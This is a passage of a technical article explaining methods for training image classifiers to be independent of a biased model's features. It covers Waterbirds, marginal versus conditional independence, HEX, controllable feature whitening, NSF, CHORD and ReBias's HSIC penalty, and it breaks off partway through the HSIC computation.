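# Training a classifier to be independent of a biased model's features

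## The problem, and two meanings of independence

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs, such as photographs, into a fixed set of classes. Engineers usually make one by training a neural network on labelled examples, adjusting the network's internal numbers until its average error on those examples is small. A network trained this way, with no further correction, is called a vanilla model. Vanilla models can fail badly when the training data contain a pattern that does not hold where people will use the classifier. The survey *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes networks that were trained to recognize pneumonia in chest X-rays but relied on metal tokens in scans from particular hospitals.

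The metal token is a bias feature, also called a spurious feature or shortcut. A bias feature is a property of the input that predicts the label in the training data but not in the conditions of use. Signs of disease in the lung are core features, which predict the label in both settings. One family of remedies starts with a biased model, which predicts the label largely from the bias feature, and trains or constructs a second predictor that does not depend on what the biased model uses. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls the training version "be different" supervision. Researchers usually take "different" to mean "independent", but they use "independent" in several senses.

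### Birds on the wrong background

The standard example is Waterbirds, a dataset of doctored bird photographs. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, cropped birds out of their original pictures and pasted them onto water scenes (ocean or lake) or land scenes (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear over water and 95% of the landbirds over land, so the background is a bias feature and the bird is the core feature. The dataset is still in use, and *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports results on it and on a version with corrected labels.

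Of the 4,795 training images, 3,498 show landbirds on land and 1,057 show waterbirds on water. A classifier that used only the background would classify these images correctly, and they make up 95% of the training set. *Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020) calls such examples bias-aligned. The other 240 images (184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land) are bias-conflicting, because the same classifier would get them wrong.

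Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard ResNet-50, a common image network, until it classified every training image correctly. Its average test accuracy was 97.3%, but its worst-group accuracy, meaning its accuracy on the combination of bird and background it handled worst, was 60.0%. When they stopped training early, worst-group accuracy fell to 6.7% while the average fell only to 93.8%, so the two networks would look similar to anyone who saw only the averages.

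Average accuracy is so uninformative because of how people compute it. Bahng, Chun and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning De-biased Representations with Biased Representations* that the usual protocol splits a single source of data at random into training and test sets, so the test set inherits the regularity. Sagawa's group balanced the backgrounds in their test set but weighted each group's accuracy by its share of the training data, so bias-conflicting images still made up only about 5% of the score. In *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts* (2023), a vanilla model's average accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 98.1% with the groups weighted by their training proportions to 88.1% with the four groups weighted equally. Its accuracy on the worst group was 70.7%.

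### Features, outputs and simplicity bias

The earlier layers of a neural network turn the input into a set of numbers that describe it, called internal features, and pass them to the final layer. The final layer takes weighted sums of these features and converts them into outputs, typically a probability for each class. The features can therefore contain information that has little effect on the outputs.

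In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained a vanilla model on Waterbirds that reached 73.8% worst-group accuracy on ordinary test images and 93.7% on the same birds against plain grey. With a training set that had no bias-conflicting images at all, the two figures were 38.4% and 94%. So the networks had learned to recognize the birds, but their final layers gave the background too much weight. These networks were pretrained on ImageNet, a large general image collection, which surely helped, though the same group found similar results on other datasets without pretraining.

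The heavy weight on the background has to do with simplicity bias, the tendency of trained networks to rely on simple predictive features and ignore complex ones that predict as well or better. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measured a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify well with it. In one experiment, they stacked a handwritten 0 or 1 on top of a photograph of a car or a truck, so that each half alone determined the label. Shuffling the photographs among the images barely changed the networks' outputs, while shuffling the digits reduced performance to chance. On synthetic data, the networks preferred the simple feature even when it predicted the label less well than the complex ones.

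It is less clear how much of the neglected half survives inside the network. Kirichenko and colleagues could recover the complex feature from the internal features with high accuracy in most versions of this task, but this was harder in the car-and-truck version with a perfectly predictive digit. On that same dataset, however, *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) found that the top-ranked components of trained networks do respond to the photograph.

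A misleading pattern in the training data does no harm if it is harder to learn than the task. Nam and colleagues coloured handwritten digits so that colour and digit nearly always went together. A network trained to name the digit scored 50.3% on test data where the two were unrelated, against 96.4% for a network trained on unbiased data. When the network was trained to name the colour instead, its accuracy was only 0.03 points lower than with unbiased training. The amount of data also matters. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) describe a learner as behaving as if it were minimizing the length of a rule's description plus a penalty for the rule's errors, which grows with the number of examples. The learner therefore favours a simple shortcut on a small dataset, but switches to a more complex and more accurate rule once there are enough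 examples for the reduction in errors to outweigh the longer description.

### Right angles and independence

Two linear classifiers can be considered independent if they are orthogonal. A linear classifier multiplies each input number by a weight, adds up the results and compares the sum with a threshold. Two such classifiers are orthogonal if their weight vectors meet at right angles, meaning the dot product θ₁ᵀθ₂ is zero. Moving an input along one classifier's weight vector then changes that classifier's score but not the other's. *Controlling Directions Orthogonal to a Classifier* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2022) starts from this definition.

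Orthogonality depends only on the weights, while independence depends on how the outputs behave over a population of inputs. We write g for the biased model's output, f for the new predictor's output and Y for the true label.

- **Marginal independence:** P(f = a | g = b) = P(f = a) for all values a and b. Knowing the biased model's output says nothing about the new predictor's output.
- **Conditional independence:** P(f = a | g = b, Y = y) = P(f = a | Y = y) for all a, b and y. The same holds, but only among examples that share a true label.

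Orthogonal weights guarantee neither kind of independence. If each input is a pair of equal numbers, and one classifier reads only the first number while the other reads only the second, their weight vectors, (1, 0) and (0, 1), are orthogonal, but their outputs are identical on every input. Teneggi and Sulam (2024), in *I Bet You Did Not Mean That*, prove that a zero dot product and statistical independence are different conditions; they coincide only under special assumptions, such as normally distributed inputs with angles measured relative to their covariance.

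Independence can also be required of the network's internal features or only of its outputs. The first requirement is stricter, because if the internal features are independent of g, so is anything the final layer computes from them, whereas independent outputs don't guarantee independent features. Kirichenko and colleagues repaired their vanilla models by retraining only the final layer, which greatly reduced the influence of background information on the outputs but left that information in the internal features. A method that makes the outputs independent may therefore leave the internal features far from independent.

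The terminology in the literature is confusing. Xu and colleagues extend the word "orthogonal" to non-linear classifiers, calling two variables orthogonal if they jointly determine the input and are conditionally independent given the label. Their example is the foreground objects and background scenes of natural images.

### What marginal independence costs

The choice between marginal and conditional independence can determine whether the new predictor is any good. Suppose we have 500 photographs of waterbirds and 500 of landbirds, and a biased model whose output matches the label on 95% of each class. We want the most accurate predictor that is marginally independent of that output. This predictor must answer "waterbird" at the same rate whatever the biased model outputs, and in this example we set that rate to one half.

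| Biased model's output | Waterbirds | Landbirds | Most the new predictor can get right |
|---|---|---|---|
| "waterbird" | 475 | 25 | 250 + 25 = 275 |
| "landbird" | 25 | 475 | 25 + 250 = 275 |

In the top row, the predictor answers "waterbird" 250 times, and at best all of these answers are correct. It also answers "landbird" 250 times, but the row contains only 25 landbirds, so at least 225 of these answers are wrong and at most 275 answers in the row are correct. The same limit applies to the bottom row, with the classes swapped. The predictor therefore gets at most 550 out of 1,000 right, or 55%, which is slightly better than the 50% expected from random guessing.

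A different rate does not help. If the predictor answers "waterbird" 60% of the time, the top row's maximum rises to 325 and the bottom row's falls to 225. In general, let p be the rate at which the biased model matches the label, with p at least 1/2, and let q be the rate of "waterbird" answers. For q between 1 − p and p, the best possible accuracy is q + (1 − p) in the top row and (1 − p) + (1 − q) in the bottom row. The rows are equally large, so the overall ceiling is their average:

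1/2 + (1 − p)

The rate q cancels out, and values of q outside that range do worse. The formula assumes that the biased model errs equally often in both classes. If all 50 of its errors were on landbirds, the ceiling would be about 59%.

A perfect predictor violates marginal independence, since it answers "waterbird" on 95% of the top row and 5% of the bottom row. But it satisfies conditional independence, because it always answers "waterbird" for waterbirds and "landbird" for landbirds, whatever the biased model outputs. For an imperfect predictor, conditional independence requires that its error rate within each class be the same whether the biased model is right or wrong. For example, if it is right on 90% of the waterbirds that the biased model classifies correctly, it must also be right on 90% of the waterbirds that the biased model gets wrong.

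Researchers on algorithmic fairness had earlier studied the same two conditions, with a protected attribute such as sex or race in place of the biased model's output. Demographic parity requires decisions to be independent of the attribute. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) proposed equalized odds, which requires decisions to be independent of the attribute given the true outcome. The paper objected to demographic parity partly because it rules out the perfect predictor whenever outcome and attribute are correlated, while equalized odds always allows it. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) showed that under demographic parity, the error rates in the two groups must add up to at least the difference between the groups' base rates. In the bird example, the base rates of waterbirds are 95% and 5%, so the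 two error rates add up to at least 90%. Because the groups are the same size, the average error is at least 45%, which gives the same 55% ceiling on accuracy as before.

Whether conditional or marginal independence is the right choice depends on the causal structure of the data. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) studies predictors whose output would stay the same if only the bias feature changed. If the label causes the input, as a bird's species affects how it looks in a picture, such a predictor must satisfy conditional independence. If the input causes the label, as the text of a product review affects how many readers vote it helpful, and an outside common cause links the bias feature to the label, the predictor must satisfy marginal independence.

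Makar and D'Amour (2022), in *Fairness and robustness in anti-causal prediction*, tested both kinds of independence on chest X-rays, where the label causes the input. They sampled the training data so that 90% of pneumonia patients were women and 90% of healthy patients were men. A standard network did best on test data with the same mix, but got worse quickly as the mix changed. A penalty on marginal dependence overcorrected, as the theory predicts.

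Conditional independence has two limits even where it is the right criterion. First, a predictor that gives the same answer to every input satisfies it, so any method must also reward accuracy. Second, Veitch's group showed that counterfactual invariance implies conditional independence, but the converse is false. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (2023) shows that conditional independence puts no bound on how often predictions would change if someone altered the bias feature.

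### The unbiased reference

The 55% ceiling applies to the biased data. On data where the biased model's output matches the label only half the time, the formula gives a ceiling of 100%, and a perfect predictor can be marginally independent of that output. The choice of data on which a method enforces independence therefore matters a great deal, and many methods use an unbiased reference, which is data in which the bias feature does not predict the label. Such outside information, which comes in several forms, is hard to do without because the training labels don't specify that the classifier should recognize the bird rather than the background.

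- **Labelled training data.** Kirichenko and colleagues retrain the final layer on a small set in which every combination of bird and background is equally common.
- **Unlabelled data.** Birds and backgrounds mix freely in these images, but nobody has recorded which birds they show.
- **Reweighted training data.** Makar and D'Amour weight each example by P(Y)P(V)/P(Y, V), where V is the bias feature. If V matched the label as often as the biased model does in the bird example, each bias-conflicting image would count 19 times as much as a bias-aligned one. The method needs the value of V for every training example, and at least some bias-conflicting examples to weight up.
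- **Validation data**, for choosing settings and deciding when to stop training. The reference is easy to overlook here. Kirichenko and colleagues observe that even methods designed to work without labels for the bias feature had tuned their settings on validation sets rich in bias-conflicting examples.
- **Test data.** Nam and colleagues build theirs with the same number of examples for every pairing of label and bias feature.

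## Removing linear dependence: HEX and controllable feature whitening

Full independence is hard to enforce during training because two outputs can depend on each other in many ways, and measures that capture all of them, such as mutual information, take a lot of computation to estimate. Linear dependence is much easier to remove. Two quantities are linearly dependent if their covariance, the average product of their deviations from their means, is not zero, and matrix algebra can make it exactly zero. HEX and controllable feature whitening remove only this linear dependence. HEX removes the part of a network's outputs that can be predicted linearly from a texture detector's outputs. Controllable feature whitening removes the correlation between a network's internal features and those of a second network that recognizes the bias feature.

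### HEX: subtracting what texture explains

Wang, He and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Robust Representations by Projecting Superficial Statistics Out*, wanted image classifiers that would work on kinds of pictures absent from the training data. They assumed that the bias feature is texture, so they needed a component that measures texture but can't recognize objects. They started from the grey-level co-occurrence matrix, an old computer vision tool that counts neighbouring pixels. For the horizontal direction:

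G(k, l) = number of pixels of brightness k whose right-hand neighbour has brightness l

The matrix records which shades are next to each other but not where, so it contains a lot about texture and little about shape. Plain counting gives a network no gradient to learn from, so Wang's group replaced the counts with soft thresholds of the form min(max(a − φ, 0), 1), where a is a pixel value and φ is an adjustable number. They also reduced the 256 shades to 16, making G a 16 × 16 matrix. A small network then turns G into texture features. They call the trainable version a neural grey-level co-occurrence matrix.

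To check that the texture layer ignores shape, they pooled four collections of digit images, trained the layer to recognize digits, and then tested what a simple classifier could predict from its features. The classifier identified an image's collection 73.8% of the time (chance is 25%), but the digit only 16.1% of the time (chance is 10%). With an ordinary one-layer network in place of the texture layer, the figures were 68.6% and 44.7%.

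The full model has a main network, which produces image features, alongside the texture layer. The final layer computes three sets of scores: F_A from both kinds of features, F_G from the texture features alone, and F_P from the image features alone. Each set is a table with one row per image in the current batch and one column per class. Training uses a fourth table:

F_L = (I − F_G (F_Gᵀ F_G)⁻¹ F_Gᵀ) F_A

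This is the residual of a linear regression. It is what remains of each column of F_A after subtracting the combination of texture scores that best predicts it.

Suppose a batch of four images has texture scores (1, 1, −1, −1) and combined scores (3, 1, 0, −2) for one class. Subtracting the texture scores from the combined scores gives (2, 0, 1, −1), which is still correlated with texture. The regression instead subtracts the best-fitting multiple of the texture scores, here 1.5 times them, which gives (1.5, −0.5, 1.5, −0.5). The dot product of this result with the texture scores is zero. A zero dot product is the same as zero covariance only if at least one of the two columns averages zero, as the texture scores do here. The matrix inverse exists only if the batch contains at least as many images as there are classes, which is rarely a problem.

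The projection does not use the true labels, so HEX aims at a linear form of marginal independence. At test time the classifier uses F_P, which skips both the texture layer and the projection, so nothing guarantees that the final predictions are uncorrelated with texture. Wang's group also tried using F_L at test time and saw no significant difference on their synthetic datasets. On photographs of office objects, however, F_L was much worse in all three settings, with accuracy falling from 37.8% to 15.1% in one.

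Their main results are mixed but mostly favourable:

- **Faces with added backgrounds.** They pasted animated faces onto backgrounds that were correlated with the facial expression in training but not in testing. As they strengthened the correlation over ten levels, most methods got worse while HEX stayed fairly stable.
- **Rotated digits.** HEX averaged 95.8% on rotation angles left out of training, against 95.3% for the best competitor.
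- **Photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches.** Training on three of these styles and testing on the fourth, HEX averaged 70.2%. The same network without HEX averaged 67.0%, and a model about three times the size averaged 70.3%.
- **Office objects.** HEX raised accuracy from 11.2% to 14.7% when the test photographs had unfamiliar backgrounds. In the two settings where the test backgrounds resembled some of the training ones, it lowered accuracy, from 40.5% to 34.3% and from 40.0% to 37.8%. Wang's group took this pattern as a sign that HEX really does ignore backgrounds.

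They also report some weaknesses. HEX slightly reduces accuracy on ordinary digits because the texture layer picks up a little shape, which the projection then removes. Training sometimes fluctuates dramatically, and it can end in a trivial solution where the texture scores are useless and HEX is no better than ordinary training.

HEX needs no labels for the bias feature, but the user must know in advance that the bias is in the texture. HEX did slightly worse than a vanilla model when the bias was a person's gender, in later tests reported in *Controllable Feature Whitening for Hyperparameter-Free Bias Mitigation* (Cho, Cho and colleagues, 2025).

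### Controllable feature whitening

Cho's group replaced the hand-designed texture detector with a network that learns the bias feature from labels. Their main test case is bFFHQ, a dataset of face photographs in which the task is to tell young people from old ones. In the training set, 99.5% of the faces are young women or old men, so gender is the bias feature. The method has four steps:

1. Train a vanilla model on the biased data and freeze its encoder, meaning all the layers before the final one. The encoder turns each image into a target feature vector z_t.
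2. Add a second encoder, which produces a bias feature vector z_b of the same length. Its job is to predict the bias label, here gender.
3. Join the two vectors into one vector z and whiten it, so that every component has variance 1 and no two components are correlated. Then split the result back into a target half and a bias half.
4. Train a new linear classifier to predict age from the whitened target half, and another to predict gender from the whitened bias half. The second encoder learns at the same time, through the whitening step. At test time, only the age classifier's answer counts.

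The whitening formula is

z̃ = Σ^(−1/2) (z − μ)

where μ is the mean of z and Σ is its covariance matrix.

Step 4 matters because whitening alone doesn't remove gender from the target half. Suppose each half is a single number, t and b, with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8. The symmetric inverse square root of Σ gives a whitened target of 1.49t − 0.75b and a whitened bias of 1.49b − 0.75t. These two are uncorrelated, but the whitened target still has a correlation of 0.45 with the original b. Whitening removes gender from the target half only to the extent that the whitened bias half captures gender, which the gender classifier trains it to do.

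A covariance matrix has many inverse square roots, and the choice among them affects the results. Cho's group used an iterative approximation that keeps the whitened target close to the original features. With five iterations it reached 79.8% on bias-conflicting faces, while two standard alternatives reached 72.7% and 71.4%.

### What the blended covariance does

"Controllable" refers to how the method computes Σ. Cho and colleagues blend two covariance matrices:

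Σ_λ = λ Σ_u + (1 − λ) Σ_b

The biased matrix Σ_b weights each combination of age and gender by its share of the training data. The "unbiased" matrix Σ_u gives all four combinations equal weight. In bFFHQ, bias-conflicting faces receive 0.5% of the weight at λ = 0, about 13% at λ = 0.25 and 50% at λ = 1.

To see what this changes, let f be the age classifier's score, with higher meaning younger, and let B be 1 for women and 0 for men. A standard identity splits their covariance into two parts:

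Cov(f, B) = (average covariance within each age class) + P(young) P(old) (m_young − m_old) (r_young − r_old)

Here m is the mean score in each age class and r is the proportion of women in that class. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, use this identity to prove that if the label and the bias feature are associated, a linear score can be uncorrelated with the bias feature both overall and within each class only if it has the same mean in every class. Such a score carries no linear information about the label.

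At λ = 0, whitening pushes the overall covariance on the biased data towards zero, which is the linear version of demographic parity, or marginal independence. In bFFHQ, r_young − r_old is about 0.99, so if the classifier gives young people higher scores on average, the second part is large and positive. The first part must then be negative, which means that the classifier overcorrects and gives women lower "young" scores than men of the same age class.

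At λ = 1, the reweighting makes the proportion of women equal in both age classes, so the second part disappears. Whitening then only requires the covariances within the classes to average to zero, which a perfect classifier satisfies. This is close to equalized odds, or conditional independence, but not quite the same even for linear dependence, because a positive covariance among the young could cancel a negative one among the old.

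When the label and bias feature are independent, equalized odds implies demographic parity, but the reverse does not hold, although Cho's group state that the two criteria are then equivalent. He's group give a counterexample with two independent coin flips, one for the label and one for the bias feature. An output that indicates whether the two coins match is independent of the bias feature overall, but anyone who knows the label can work out the bias feature from it. Training for accuracy makes such an extreme case unlikely. In Cho's measurements on the training set, λ = 0 gave small violations of demographic parity and large ones of equalized odds, and λ = 1 gave the opposite, as intended.

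He's group also used 19,237 chest X-rays to measure how much choosing the wrong target hurts performance. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the bias feature was a chest tube, which doctors use to treat the condition. They scored classifiers by AUROC, the probability that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. A linear classifier scored 0.907 on the original features. After they used the method from *LEACE* (2023) to remove all linear information about the tube across both classes combined, it scored 0.731, and treated collapsed lungs had become harder to detect than untreated ones. When they instead removed linear information about the tube within each class, it scored 0.865.

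### Results on faces

This is the ablation by Cho's group on bFFHQ. "Loss weighting" means giving bias-aligned examples less weight in the training loss.

| Version | Unbiased accuracy | Bias-conflicting accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 78.0% | 56.9% |
| Vanilla with loss weighting | 78.5% | 56.2% |
| Whitening, λ = 0 | 80.0% | 80.6% |
| Whitening, λ = 0.25 | 83.9% | 78.1% |
| Whitening, λ = 0.25, with loss weighting | 84.6% | 79.8% |

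Most of the gain on bias-conflicting faces comes from whitening at λ = 0. Raising λ to 0.25 lowers accuracy on those faces by 2.5 points but raises unbiased accuracy by 3.9 points, because the features keep more information about age. Larger values do worse, with the gap between bias-aligned and bias-conflicting accuracy widening as λ grows. Cho's group attributes this to overfitting, since reweighting a few old women and young men doesn't make them more varied.

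Setting λ = 0 works surprisingly well. Strict marginal independence from gender would limit accuracy to about 50.5% on data as biased as this training set. Yet the λ = 0 classifier gets 80.6% of bias-conflicting faces right, and about 79% of bias-aligned ones if the unbiased score weights the two kinds equally, so its answers must still depend heavily on gender in the marginal sense. Whitening constrains only covariances, and only on the data used to compute them, and this weaker constraint seems to have helped here.

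Cho's group chose λ = 0.25 from their bFFHQ results and kept it for every other dataset, which is why they call the method hyperparameter-free in practice. The other datasets are the fairer test because λ was not tuned on them. One is CelebA, which contains about 200,000 celebrity photographs labelled with attributes such as hair colour. When the task was to recognize blond hair and the bias feature was gender, whitening raised worst-group accuracy from 16.5% to 84.0% with a ResNet-18 network and from 47.2% to 91.0% with the larger ResNet-50.

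On another CelebA task, predicting whether the dataset's annotators labeled someone attractive, they measured violations of equalized odds directly. With gender as the bias feature, the violation fell from 27.8 to 4.2 points and accuracy rose slightly, from 79.6% to 80.3%. With age as the bias feature, the violation fell less, from 16.8 to 10.4 points.

The method did much worse at recognizing heavy makeup. Bias-conflicting accuracy rose from 33.8% to 60.9%, but unbiased accuracy rose only from 62.0% to 65.4%, so accuracy on bias-aligned faces must have dropped a lot. Worst-group accuracy was 48.2%, which is below chance for a yes-or-no question, and results varied widely between runs. EnD, an earlier method that also uses bias labels, had lower bias-conflicting accuracy (53.7%) but much higher unbiased accuracy (75.9%). A likely reason for the poor result is that very few men in CelebA wear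 heavy makeup, so the method has to estimate that group's covariance from few photographs.

### What zero covariance leaves behind

Zero covariance doesn't imply independence. Suppose a bias feature b is −1 or +1 with equal probability, and a target feature t takes one of three equally likely values in each case:

| b | Possible values of t | Mean of t |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −2, 1, 1 | 0 |
| +1 | 2, −1, −1 | 0 |

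The mean of t is the same for both values of b, so the covariance is zero, and the best linear prediction of b from t is a constant. But t completely determines b, since no value of t appears in both rows.

Cho's group accept this because the last layer of their classifier is linear. They argue that if no linear layer can estimate the bias features from the whitened target features, the last layer can't use them either. They add that deep networks tend to learn features that let a linear layer separate the classes, so most of what matters should be linear. They also note that zero covariance does imply independence for normally distributed features, and that very wide networks behave approximately like normal distributions, though they concede that this theory doesn't strictly apply to their networks.

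The argument has a gap because the decision isn't linear, even though the score is. A classifier that outputs "yes" whenever t is above zero is linear in the usual sense, and its average score is the same for both values of b. But it outputs "yes" two-thirds of the time when b = −1 and one-third when b = +1.

In *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022) worked out when a linear last layer's answers can't reveal a concept. Features are "guarded" against a concept if no classifier of a given type can use them to predict the concept better than a constant guess. For two-class problems, they proved that if features are guarded against linear classifiers with thresholded outputs, then the answers of such a classifier can't reveal the concept either. Being guarded in this way is a stronger condition than zero covariance, and the example above fails it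 because the rule "t is above zero" predicts b correctly two-thirds of the time.

A linear classifier with more than two classes can reveal a concept even when its features are guarded. Suppose four equal clusters of points lie in a plane, one in each quadrant, and the concept is whether a point's two coordinates have the same sign. No straight line separates the two kinds of points, but a linear classifier with four classes can predict the quadrant, which determines the concept. This matters for controllable feature whitening because one of its benchmarks, Corrupted CIFAR-10, has ten classes.

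A lot of information can survive linear removal. He and colleagues used the linear method of *LEACE* to remove attributes from the features of four image models, testing 85 pairs of CelebA attributes. On new photographs, linear classifiers could barely detect the removed attribute, with average AUROCs of 0.54 to 0.55, but small nonlinear networks scored between 0.86 and 0.90. Linear removal may therefore be good enough if only a linear layer will ever use the features, but adding a nonlinear classifier on top can bring the bias back.

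### Doing without bias labels

The main drawback of controllable feature whitening is that someone has to know what the bias feature is and label every training example for it. The method uses these labels to train the second encoder and to compute Σ_u.

Whitening might provide part of the benefit even without a bias encoder or bias labels. In *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) used neither. They whitened the features of a frozen network and trained a linear classifier on them. Worst-group accuracy rose by 13.5 points on Waterbirds and also improved on CelebA, but it did not change significantly on MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs in which negation words are the bias feature.

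Their explanation is that training usually penalizes large weights in a linear classifier. A feature that varies a lot can change the score with only a small weight, so using it incurs little penalty, and simple bias features such as backgrounds often vary a lot. Whitening removes this advantage by giving every direction the same variance. It won't help if the bias feature doesn't have high variance, which may be the case for negation words. The main ablations by Cho's group don't test whitening the target features alone, so it is unclear how much of their improvement comes from this effect.

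Two more recent methods guess which examples are bias-conflicting. The first is NSF ("neutralizing spurious features"), which Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Let Samples Speak*. NSF computes the average feature vector of each class and treats an example as bias-conflicting if it lies closer to another class's average than to its own. A waterbird photographed on land may lie closer to the average landbird. Within each class, NSF takes the midpoint between the mean of the suspected bias-conflicting examples and the mean of the rest. It then learns to rescale each feature so that all of the class's examples move towards that midpoint, which shrinks the features on which the two groups differ. Finally, it trains a new classifier on equal numbers of examples from both groups. The goal is much the same as with λ = 1, to bring the two group means together within each class, but NSF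 uses guessed groups instead of labelled ones.

The guess works only if the bias feature is strong enough. In the simple model that Li and colleagues analyse, the condition comes down to

(2ρ − 1) B² > 1

where ρ is the rate at which the bias feature matches the label and B is the size of the bias feature relative to the core feature. If the match rate is 95%, as in Waterbirds, the bias feature needs to be only about 5% larger than the core feature. At 75%, it must be about 41% larger. Li's group acknowledge that NSF may not work for weaker biases.

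The same group's next method, CHORD (*Let Samples Sing in Chorus*, Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), looks for bias-conflicting examples in several networks' features, because a bias that is hard to see in one network's features may be obvious in another's. CHORD uses each network's features to split every class into typical examples and outliers. It then tests each split on the features of the model it is correcting, by shrinking the differences between the two groups and checking which outliers move back to their own class. It gives those examples extra weight when training the new classifier. The additional networks aren't needed after training.

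The table gives worst-group accuracy. Group DRO, which does use bias labels, trains a network to do well on its worst group.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA (blond hair) | MultiNLI | CivilComments | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 72.6% | 47.2% | 68.1% | 57.1% | 31.2% |
| NSF | 91.1% | 84.3% | 73.1% | 79.5% | 70.2% |
| CHORD | 93.1% | 89.1% | 75.3% | 80.5% | 71.4% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% | 74.5% |

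CivilComments contains online comments labelled as toxic or not, with mentions of demographic groups as the bias feature, and CheXpert contains chest X-rays. On the CelebA task, controllable feature whitening reached 91.0% with the same type of network. CHORD comes within two points of that without bias labels, and NSF is almost seven points behind.

When Li and colleagues replaced the splits proposed by the additional networks with random ones, CHORD's worst-group accuracy on CelebA fell from 89.1% to 75.3%, so the quality of the guesses matters. Avoiding labels also has an advantage, because the attribute people choose to annotate may not be the one the model relies on. On a set of emotional speech recordings, CHORD improved average worst-group accuracy from 59.6% to 67.0% across five ways of grouping the speakers by sex, race and age. Versions of Group DRO trained with the matching labels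 averaged 59.2%, although Li's group did not tune them.

However, both methods need validation data in addition to the biased training set. They take a vanilla model's frozen features and do all their correcting on the validation data, using class labels but no bias labels. In Waterbirds, the validation set has a much higher proportion of bias-conflicting photographs than the training set, so it serves as an unbiased reference even without bias labels. CelebA's validation set is about as imbalanced as its training set, so the results there are stronger evidence that these methods can replace bias labels. Because neither method retrains the encoder, the frozen features must already contain the core feature in a form that a linear classifier can use.

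## ReBias: penalizing dependence on models biased by design

HEX needs a hand-built texture detector, and controllable feature whitening needs a bias label for every training image. Such labels are hard to get when the bias feature is texture, because nobody can list all the textures in a photo collection or record which ones each photo contains. Bahng and colleagues observed that it is often easier to build a network that can detect little except the bias feature. Their method, ReBias, trains such a network on the ordinary class labels, so it mainly learns that feature. ReBias also trains the main network with a penalty for depending on the biased one. Unlike the other two methods, it penalizes nonlinear as well as linear dependence.

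### Networks that can see little else

An image network slides small grids of weights, called filters, over the picture. The part of the picture that can affect one internal feature is that feature's receptive field. Each added layer of filters widens the receptive field, unless the filters are only one pixel wide. Four layers of 7×7 filters, moved one pixel at a time, give a receptive field 25 pixels across, which is most of a 28-pixel-wide digit image. With four layers of 1×1 filters, the receptive field is a single pixel, so a feature can depend on whether that pixel is red but not on whether it belongs to a curve.

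Bahng's group used three pairs of networks:

| Bias feature | Biased network g | Main network f |
|---|---|---|
| Background colour of digits | Four layers of 1×1 filters | Four layers of 7×7 filters |
| Texture of photographed objects | BagNet18, which combines evidence from small patches | ResNet18, which sees large regions |
| Static cues in videos of human actions | 2D ResNet18, which looks at single frames | 3D ResNet18, which also looks across frames |

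In each pair, the main network can use more of the input at once, but nothing forces it to. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, co-written by one of ReBias's inventors, points out that a large filter padded with zeros behaves exactly like a small one. The class of restricted networks, G, is therefore a subset of the models the main network can become. Because of simplicity bias, a vanilla model is likely to end up in or near G.

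### Recall and precision

Not every restricted architecture will do. Let X be the input, B the bias feature and S the core feature. Bahng's group require two things of the class G:

- **Recall:** for every joint distribution of B and X, some g in G approximates p(B | X). In other words, G always contains a network that can detect the bias feature.
- **Precision:** for every g in G, g(X) is independent of S given B. Once we know the bias feature, the biased network's output says nothing more about the core feature.

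If recall fails, the main network can rely on a bias feature that no network in G detects, and the penalty won't prevent it. *RC2020 Report* (Chakraborty and Das, 2021), an independent attempt to reproduce ReBias, gives the examples of a misleading shape and a misleading object in the background. A small receptive field does not make a network more prone to these biases than the main network is, so ReBias does not train the main network to ignore them.

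If precision fails, some networks in G use the core feature, and the penalty pushes the main network away from that feature when it should be learning it. This probably happens to some extent with photographs, since a small patch can contain an animal's eye or part of a wheel.

Even with coloured digits, the 1×1 network seems to learn more than colour. It averages its features over the whole image, so it can estimate how much of the image the white digit covers, and a 1 covers less than an 8. Chakraborty and Das trained this network alone and tested it on digits with randomly assigned background colours, where a network that used only colour would score 10%. The 1×1 network scored 10% when colour matched digit in at least 98% of the training images, but it scored 15.5% when the match rate was 85%, so it must have picked up something about the digits themselves.

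### Measuring dependence with HSIC

ReBias measures dependence with the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC), which Gretton, Bousquet and colleagues (2005) introduced in *Measuring Statistical Dependence with Hilbert-Schmidt Norms*. Covariance measures only linear dependence. But if two quantities are dependent in any way, some function of the first is correlated with some function of the second. HSIC replaces each output with a long list of functions of it, computes the covariance between every entry in one list and every entry in the other, and adds up the squared covariances.

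The lists can be infinitely long because nobody has to write them down. The calculation only needs the dot product between the lists for two examples, and a function called a kernel gives that directly. ReBias uses the radial basis function (RBF) kernel:

k(u, u′) = exp(−‖u − u′‖² / 2σ²)

The kernel acts as a similarity score. It equals 1 when two outputs are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a speed set by the width σ. For n examples, the calculation has four steps:

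1. Fill an n × n matrix K with the similarities between the main network's outputs, so that K_ij = k(f(x_i), f(x_j)).
2. Fill a second matrix L with the similarities between the biased network's outputs.
3. Centre L by subtracting its row and column means and adding back its overall mean. In matrix form this is HLH, where H is the identity matrix minus a matrix whose entries are all 1/n.
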